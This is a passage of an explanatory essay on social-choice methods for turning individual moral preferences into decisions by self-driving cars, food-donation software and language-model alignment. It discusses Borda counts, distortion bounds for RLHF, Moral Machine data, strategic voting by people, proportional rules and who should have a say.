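| Prefer B to C | 100% | 67% |
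| Order by pairwise majorities | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Average Borda points of A, B and C | 1.10, 1.45, 0.45 | 1.04, 1.19, 0.76 |
| Order by Borda count | B, A, C | B, A, C |

The first group ranks A just above B, so its models reverse the two a third of the time. The second group ranks B first and A last, so its models reverse them only 24 percent of the time. A therefore loses more votes than it gains, even though the same noise affects every voter independently.

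The Borda count is less affected by this noise because it also uses how many places separate A and B in each ranking. With three options, the noise pulls every expected score towards the middle in the same proportion, so the scores move closer together but keep their order. A first place falls from 2 points to 1.43, a last place rises from 0 to 0.57, and a middle place stays at 1. With more options the pull is uneven, so a narrow lead can still disappear.

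A rule that is robust in this sense is not necessarily the best one. The Borda count elects B in both columns, although 55 percent of the voters actually prefer A. For a designer who thinks A should win because a majority prefers it, both rules pick the wrong winner from the predictions, and the Borda count also picks the wrong winner from the true rankings. Kahng and colleagues note that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because a lead in Borda points and a head-to-head majority are different measures. The second theorem proves that fragile electorates exist but does not show how common they are.

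The experiments tested only the Borda count, with 100 simulated voters and 40 options. When the voters' true rankings were all variations on one order, the predicted vote never reversed a pair at φ = 0.3 or below, even though at 0.3 each model reverses 23 percent of neighbouring pairs. At φ = 0.9 the models order neighbouring pairs nearly at random, and the predicted vote got closely matched pairs wrong almost half the time. Mistakes became rarer as one option's lead over the other grew, including when the voters belonged to two camps with opposite rankings. The experiments used the same Mallows noise as the theorem, so they show that the result holds for realistic numbers of voters but do not test whether real errors follow that pattern.

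The theorem assumes that the models err independently, that each voter's errors scatter around a stable true ranking, and that φ is the same for everybody. An accuracy of 90 percent does not establish that any of these assumptions holds. A model that underestimates how much someone cares about driving distance will misplace every distant pantry in the same direction. The food project's models also describe recipients by the same seven features for all voters, so an important omission would affect everyone. Because the project is small, its designers could check whether the errors cancel by having all the voters rank the recipients for the same few donations and comparing that vote with the predicted one.

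The Moral Machine data meet the assumptions less well. Each model is learned from about 14 answers, all the models lack the same feature, and much of their content comes from the software's default. The theorem is also of little help when a car can only stay on course or swerve. With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, and the Mallows model gives every voter the same chance of error, as in the harmless case of a 20 percent error rate on each side. The result therefore depends on this assumption about errors, which fails if one side's supporters are closer to indifferent than the other's.

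### When choices hide the strength of a preference

Even if the predicted vote matched the real one, it might not pick the outcome with the highest average welfare (how much people value it on average). It is much easier to tell from people's choices which option they prefer than how strongly they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much welfare can be lost as a result. They studied methods that train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, but their analysis applies to any set of options.

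In their model, each person values each option between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−c(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is the person's value for an option and c measures how reliably choices follow values. The distortion of a method is the best possible average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method can miss half of the available welfare.

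Suppose c is about 4.6, so that people choose an option they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1 percent of the time. About 19 percent of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. A's average value is 0.19, about 2.3 times that of any other option. Yet when people compare A with another option, each wins about half the time, because the 19 percent who favor A almost always choose it, while the rest reject it only slightly more often than not. Comparisons between any two of the other options also split evenly. If each person answers only one question, the data look like coin tosses, and no method can pick out A, however many people take part.

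Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

when there are many options. For c = 4.6 this is 2.34. One method reaches the bound. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in an average comparison. The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a single model to everybody's choices as though one person had made them. Without further constraints it picks the same winner as the Borda count, for which the proven guarantee at c = 4.6 is only 5.5. In practice, training also keeps a language model close to its original behaviour, and the worst case can then grow exponentially with c. The Borda count's tolerance of prediction errors therefore does not make it the best rule for welfare.

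These are worst cases, and ordinary disagreements may cause much less distortion. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08, but a car can't use such a method because it has to make one choice for everybody in its path.

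The bound for one comparison does not automatically apply to someone who answers 13. Gölz and colleagues point out that an elaborate rule might use the pattern of each person's answers to find A. They were able to extend the bound to two or more comparisons only for rules, such as the Borda count, that give little or no chance to an option that loses every head-to-head contest.

The system of Noothigattu and colleagues fits a model to each person, so it could in principle measure how strongly people feel. But averaging many poor measurements does not necessarily produce a good one. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, analysed a similar procedure that estimates each person's preference by maximum likelihood within fixed limits and then averages the estimates. When each person gives only one answer, every estimate is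 at one of the limits, so the average depends only on how many people chose each option.

Repeating the question helps, but the estimates remain biased. The estimate for someone whose true preference is at the upper limit can be too low but never too high, and adding more such people does not correct this. With simple averaging, halving the difference in average value between two options at least quadruples the number of repetitions each person may need. Aiyer and Shao found corrected methods for which halving the difference adds only a fixed number of repetitions, and proved that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Their analysis treats every pair of options separately, whereas a weighted sum can combine answers to different dilemmas, so the numbers do not apply directly to the Moral Machine. The bias could still arise there, since most visitors gave too few answers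 to determine the size of their weights.

An assumption about how people's values are distributed can substitute for more answers. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that fitting one model to everyone gives too little weight to the people with the strongest preferences. For example, if 70 percent of people gain 1 point from an option and 30 percent lose 10, about 51 percent of choices favour it, although it lowers average welfare by 2.3 points. The paper's method ranks options correctly by average value if individual values are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations that did not assume symmetry, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. But the symmetry assumption is doubtful when an option strongly affects a minority, as in the 70 to 30 example.

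In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference even when each anonymous person answers only once. The proof assumes that everyone decides as the drift-diffusion model describes and needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. A single response time is weak evidence about one person, but random delays matter less in an average over many people. Delays that differ between groups remain a problem. If older respondents read more slowly, the method could treat their slowness as a sign of weak preferences and give their views too little weight, however many of them took part.

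## Whose values the result represents

Even if every individual model is accurate and everyone in the population has one, the designers still have to decide how much each person's values count. Some voters can have far more influence on the decisions than others under a plain average, although each voter's weights enter the average once.

### How many disputes a minority wins

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton study averaging the moral weights of an electorate of two groups. They assume that everyone in a group has the same weights, that the sum of the squared weights is the same for both groups, and that dilemmas vary equally in every direction. They then ask how often the car sides with the minority when the groups disagree.

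If the angle between the two groups' weights is ψ, the groups disagree on ψ/180° of all dilemmas. Let α be the minority's share of the voters. The average weights lie at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α·sin ψ / (1 − α + α·cos ψ),

and the minority wins φ/ψ of the disputes. For a minority of 30 percent at a right angle to the majority, tan φ = 0.3/0.7. That makes φ 23.2 degrees, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or 26 percent, of the disputes.

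| Angle between the groups' weights | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes won by a minority of 30% | Disputes won by a minority of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 9% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 7% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 5% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 2% |

A minority that mostly agrees with the majority wins nearly its full share of their few disputes. As the angle between the two groups' weights grows, the majority's weights cancel more of the minority's, and at 180 degrees the minority wins no disputes.

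The last column also applies to a minority that makes up 30 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the respondents. At 120 degrees, it wins 5 percent of disputes instead of 21 percent. Post-stratification could restore the lost influence, but only if a census records the trait that sets the minority apart.

"Tyranny" seems too strong a word for averaging when people answer honestly. If every person's model cast one vote on each dilemma, the 70 percent would win every dispute. With averaging, the minority wins when it cares enough more than the majority does, which means that the gap between the outcomes is more than 7/3 times as large under the minority's weights as under the majority's.

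The word fits better when people report their weights strategically. If the majority's true weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are at an angle of 120 degrees to them, the majority can shift its report away from the minority's weights, to (0.90, −0.43). The minority's best reply is then (0, 1). The average of these reports, weighted 70 to 30, is (0.63, 0), which has exactly the same direction as the majority's true weights.

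Feffer and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. Whenever there is a stable pair of reports, meaning that neither group would gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. With a minority of 30 percent, a stable pair exists if the angle is below about 155 degrees. Above that angle, at least one group could always gain by changing its report.

Feffer and colleagues say that the members of a group would not need to conspire as long as each person knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Moral Machine visitors had part of this information. According to Awad and colleagues, the site showed visitors at the end of a session how their priorities compared with the average visitor's. But visitors had little reason to distort their answers, since they were playing a game and their answers would not control any real cars. A hospital that announced a binding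 vote could expect more strategic behaviour.

### Why consistent people count for more

Feffer and colleagues assume that all weight vectors have the same length. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, people who answer more consistently get longer vectors, which affect the average more.

Suppose a quarter of voters choose to spare the car's passengers 98 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2. The other three quarters choose to spare the pedestrians 69 percent of the time, a gap of 0.5. The average gap is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125 in favour of the passengers. So the car spares its passengers, although three quarters of the voters usually choose to spare the pedestrians.

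Whether this is unfair depends on why people are inconsistent. If they waver because they hardly care which group the car spares, their views can reasonably count for less. But in the kidney studies, the people with the steadiest answers tended to rely on few features, while many of those who wavered weighed a large number. A plain average would then give more weight to people who followed a simple rule than to those who found the question hard.

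Playing longer could also have increased a visitor's influence if the software used a fixed penalty to keep the weights finite. With a single feature and a penalty of λ = 1, someone who gives the same answer 13 times gets a weight of 1.28, while someone who gives it 39 times gets 1.75.

Economists who model consumers' choices face the same difficulty, which they call the problem of scale. They often compare ratios of weights, in which each person's scale cancels out. Another remedy is to normalise each person's weight vector, dividing it by its length so that every vector has length 1.

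The three voters in the first section's example show how much depends on this choice. Voters A and B would rather the car kill one pedestrian crossing legally than three crossing illegally, while voter C prefers the opposite.

| Method | Weight on deaths | Weight on legal crossing | Score for killing one | Score for killing three | The car kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −1.70 | −1.50 | Three |
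| Average with every length set to 1 | −0.55 | −0.72 | −1.26 | −1.64 | One |
| Average with every weight on deaths set to −1 | −1.00 | −9.17 | −10.17 | −3.00 | Three |
| Median of each weight | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.80 | One |

Normalising the length removes voter C's extra influence, and the majority's preference prevails. Using ratios makes the problem worse. Voter C cares so little about the number of deaths that lawful crossing is worth 26 lives to them, and this one figure dominates the average.

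Normalising also has drawbacks. It discards real differences in how strongly people feel. A person who answered at random would get weights near zero from a fit to many answers, but normalising would turn these into a full-length vector in an arbitrary direction. It also makes the result depend on units. Counting deaths in tens would make everyone's weight on deaths ten times as large, which would not affect the decisions of a plain average but would change the normalised average. Even when all the vectors have equal length, a minority still wins less than its share of disputes.

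### Medians, lotteries and taking turns

The median in the last row of the table limits one extreme voter's influence. It also removes any individual's incentive to misreport, though a group that coordinates can still gain. It is the worst of these methods for a minority. If voters form two groups that each agree internally, the median of every weight is the majority's weight, so the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest.

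Random dictatorship means drawing one voter at random and following that person's model. In the two-group electorate, a minority of 30 percent would win 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But Feffer and colleagues cite economists who found the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. It is especially unsuitable for models built from 13 answers, because each decision would depend on a single model and all its errors.

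Chandak and colleagues propose rules under which groups in effect take turns. If 30 percent of voters always agree with one another, about 30 percent of decisions should go their way. One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, keeps a running total for each voter of the decisions they have won. Each decision adds one unit, shared among its supporters, and the rule picks the option whose supporters would end up with the lowest total.

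Suppose seven voters always want one thing and three always want another. The seven win the first two decisions, and each win counts 1/7 against each of them. A third win would bring their totals to 3/7 each, while a win for the three would bring theirs to only 1/3 each, so the three win the third decision. They also win the sixth, and either the ninth or the tenth.

Chandak and colleagues tested such rules on Moral Machine data, using their 197 country models as voters in 100 rounds. In each round, each country's model approved its favourite of 100 alternatives. They compared the rules with a single model trained on 100 answers from each country.

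The single model made the same decision as a vote that picks the most popular alternative in 84 percent of rounds. Taking equal numbers of answers from each country therefore did not blend their views in proportion. Five rules that aim for proportional results distributed satisfaction more equally, and the less satisfied countries got the decision they preferred more often. The differences would be smaller in ordinary dilemmas, where the country models mostly agree.

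A result can be more equal with little loss in average satisfaction. Chandak and colleagues also applied the rules to ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado. A rule called Proportional Approval Voting satisfied those voters almost as well on average as the usual count, and much more equally. But using that rule requires knowing all the decisions in advance, which a car's software can't do.

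Taking turns is also hard to defend when lives are at stake. A car might kill a pedestrian on Monday and spare one in an identical accident on Tuesday because it was another group's turn to decide. Taking turns seems more acceptable for food donations, where no single decision matters much and a dispatcher may handle over a hundred in a day. These rules also don't prevent strategic voting, because under any proportional rule of this kind a voter can sometimes do better by answering dishonestly.

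### Voters chosen for their part in the decision

The Moral Machine was open to anyone, whatever their connection with self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues instead recruited from the groups involved in the food charity 412 Food Rescue. All the employees who match donations to recipients took part. The other participants answered an email from the charity, so they selected themselves, as the Moral Machine's participants did, though the researchers limited the numbers and looked for a varied group.

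Participants also decided how much influence each group should have. All but one thought it should depend on people's roles, and 13 of 15 gave the employees the largest share. Lee and colleagues averaged the proposals and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of 412 Food Rescue | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
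| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteer drivers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

An employee's model thus counts for as much as those of five recipient organisations or eight donors. The voters chose these unequal weights themselves, because they thought the employees knew the whole operation and the donors agreed that their own part ended when the food left the building.

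The people who eat the donated food had no vote, although they had the most at stake. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about how donations reach them, and that the charity did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. Staff of the recipient organisations were supposed to represent them, which is reasonable for a first trial. All but one of the participants were white, and the researchers planned to recruit more people from minorities next.

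Each participant answered 40 to 50 random questions in an hour-long session, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100. Lee and colleagues could test the models of 14 participants on 50 new comparisons. The models predicted between 56 and 94 percent of each person's answers, averaging 83 percent. That average is lower than the "roughly 90%" that Noothigattu and colleagues gave for the project, but well above what a model could achieve with 13 answers.

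Participants had more control over their models than any Moral Machine visitor had. They could write their own scoring rules, see how these differed from the learned model, and choose which of the two would vote on their behalf. Of the 15 who reached this step, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

One man chose his own rules over the learned model, although his rules predicted 76 percent of his answers and the model predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices. Choosing by accuracy alone would have given him a representative he rejected. An employee found that comparing pairs made her think about daily practicalities such as driving time, while writing rules made her think about poverty. She chose the learned model because she considered driving time more important in practice.

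The other eight participants left before this stage, and their models voted without their ever having made such a choice.

The Borda count uses only each model's ranking of the recipients, so a person whose very consistent answers give their model larger weights gets no extra influence. The software then shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients, and the dispatcher makes the final decision.

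Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations. The half of recipient organisations that received the least would have got about 20 percent of the donations, compared with 5 percent under the human dispatchers. The median distance would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

Most participants said taking part made the system seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its employees gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She also wondered whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had.

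*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consult people about particular settings but do not let them make the key design decisions. Moral Machine visitors judged dilemmas, but the researchers chose the features, the formula and how to average the answers. In the food project, the features came from earlier interviews with the same groups, and the participants set the voting shares.

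### Who should have a vote

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, uses the term "standing" for the question of whose views to include. He argues that designers have to answer this question before any vote can take place and cannot leave it to the AI system. Because a vote can't decide who gets to vote, anyone who hopes to avoid ethical judgments by deferring to society still has to make at least one, about whose views to include.

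The broadest answer is that all of humanity should count. Awad and colleagues call for a "global conversation" and hope for principles that people everywhere could accept. But a worldwide average would not reflect the regional differences in their own data. Countries in their "Southern" cluster, mostly in Latin America, had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than the other clusters, and many Asian countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young.

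Letting each country's citizens vote separately avoids some of this and matches how traffic law works. Paulo and colleagues point out that a democracy can turn any majority preference into law if it respects constitutional rights. That condition matters because a national majority can vote in its own interest. They give the example of a population that is 70 percent elderly and votes to save the elderly. They think the majority's judgment should not have its usual authority in such a case.

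A third answer is to ask the people whom the decisions affect, as Lee and colleagues tried to do. Those people are fairly easy to list for a charity, but for a car they would include everyone who might cross a road, many of them children, which is close to the whole population again.

Others would leave the matter to experts. In 2017 a German ethics commission issued rules for automated driving that prohibit distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age. But Moral Machine respondents strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues say that a government may reject the public's view, but should be ready to explain why and to face an outcry when a car kills a child.

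The case for experts would be stronger if their moral intuitions were more reliable than other people's. Paulo and colleagues cite studies in which the order and wording of cases also affected professional philosophers' judgments. But those studies tested reactions to short scenarios, and a commission that debates for months and publishes its reasons may reach better judgments than its members' first reactions.

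The moral philosopher John Harris rejects the idea of a vote. In a 2020 article that Paulo and colleagues discuss, he compares the project to deciding whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. He argues that public morality developed over a long time through history, art and experience, and that the Moral Machine replaces it with "ill informed, unconsidered preferences". He adds that the law already restricts what anyone may do to innocent people. For example, English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to save themselves.

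Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, and that existing law was written for people reacting in an emergency, whereas designers decide in advance for a whole class of accidents. They add that the comparison with a flat earth works only if there is one true morality for everyone, which is disputed. Harris's criticism of how the website collected opinions is more convincing than his criticism of voting in general. His complaint about unconsidered preferences applies much more to a visitor who clicks through 13 pictures than to a volunteer who spends several hours comparing, writing and revising rules.

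Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, replied that he wanted citizens to be able to voice their preferences, particularly where specialists disagreed. He said the aim was never to use polling to settle what cars should do.

Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, doubt that the project's aims were so modest. They quote the voting-system paper's claim that the system arguably "can make credible decisions on ethical dilemmas". This is fair evidence that some of the researchers wanted the data to guide decisions, although the paper proposes voting only for cases that the law leaves open.

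Furey and Hill also argue that the website misrepresents what people think because it shows them too narrow a range of cases. In one of their examples, a car must hit either a passenger wearing a seat belt or one without. The belted passenger is more likely to survive, so saving the most lives means hitting the more careful person, which seems wrong. They say the website's dilemmas bring out only the wish to save as many lives as possible. This is overstated, since respondents also clearly favoured people crossing legally, which reflects much the same concern as the seat belt case.

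### The averages as a standard for language models

Researchers now also use the Moral Machine averages to measure how well language models align with human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. He measured the same nine preferences that Awad and colleagues had measured in people, and calculated the distance between the two sets of nine numbers. He treated a smaller distance as better alignment. A tenfold increase in a model's size reduced the distance by about 21 percent.

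Takemoto chose the Moral Machine partly because it does not reduce moral disagreement to a single correct answer, but measuring the distance to one set of averages treats those averages as the correct answer. The averages also reflect a self-selected sample and forced choices.

The score also penalises a model for following the German rules. Take the sizes of the nine preferences that Paulo and colleagues list, and suppose that a model matches eight of them but ignores social status, for which the human figure is 0.35. Its distance is 0.35. If it also ignores age (0.49), fitness (0.16) and gender (0.12), the distance is

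√(0.35² + 0.49² + 0.16² + 0.12²) = 0.63.

A model that chose at random, with no moral preferences, would be at a distance of about 1.07 from the public's preferences. A model that did not rank people by age, sex, fitness or status, but matched the public on everything else, would be more than half as far away.
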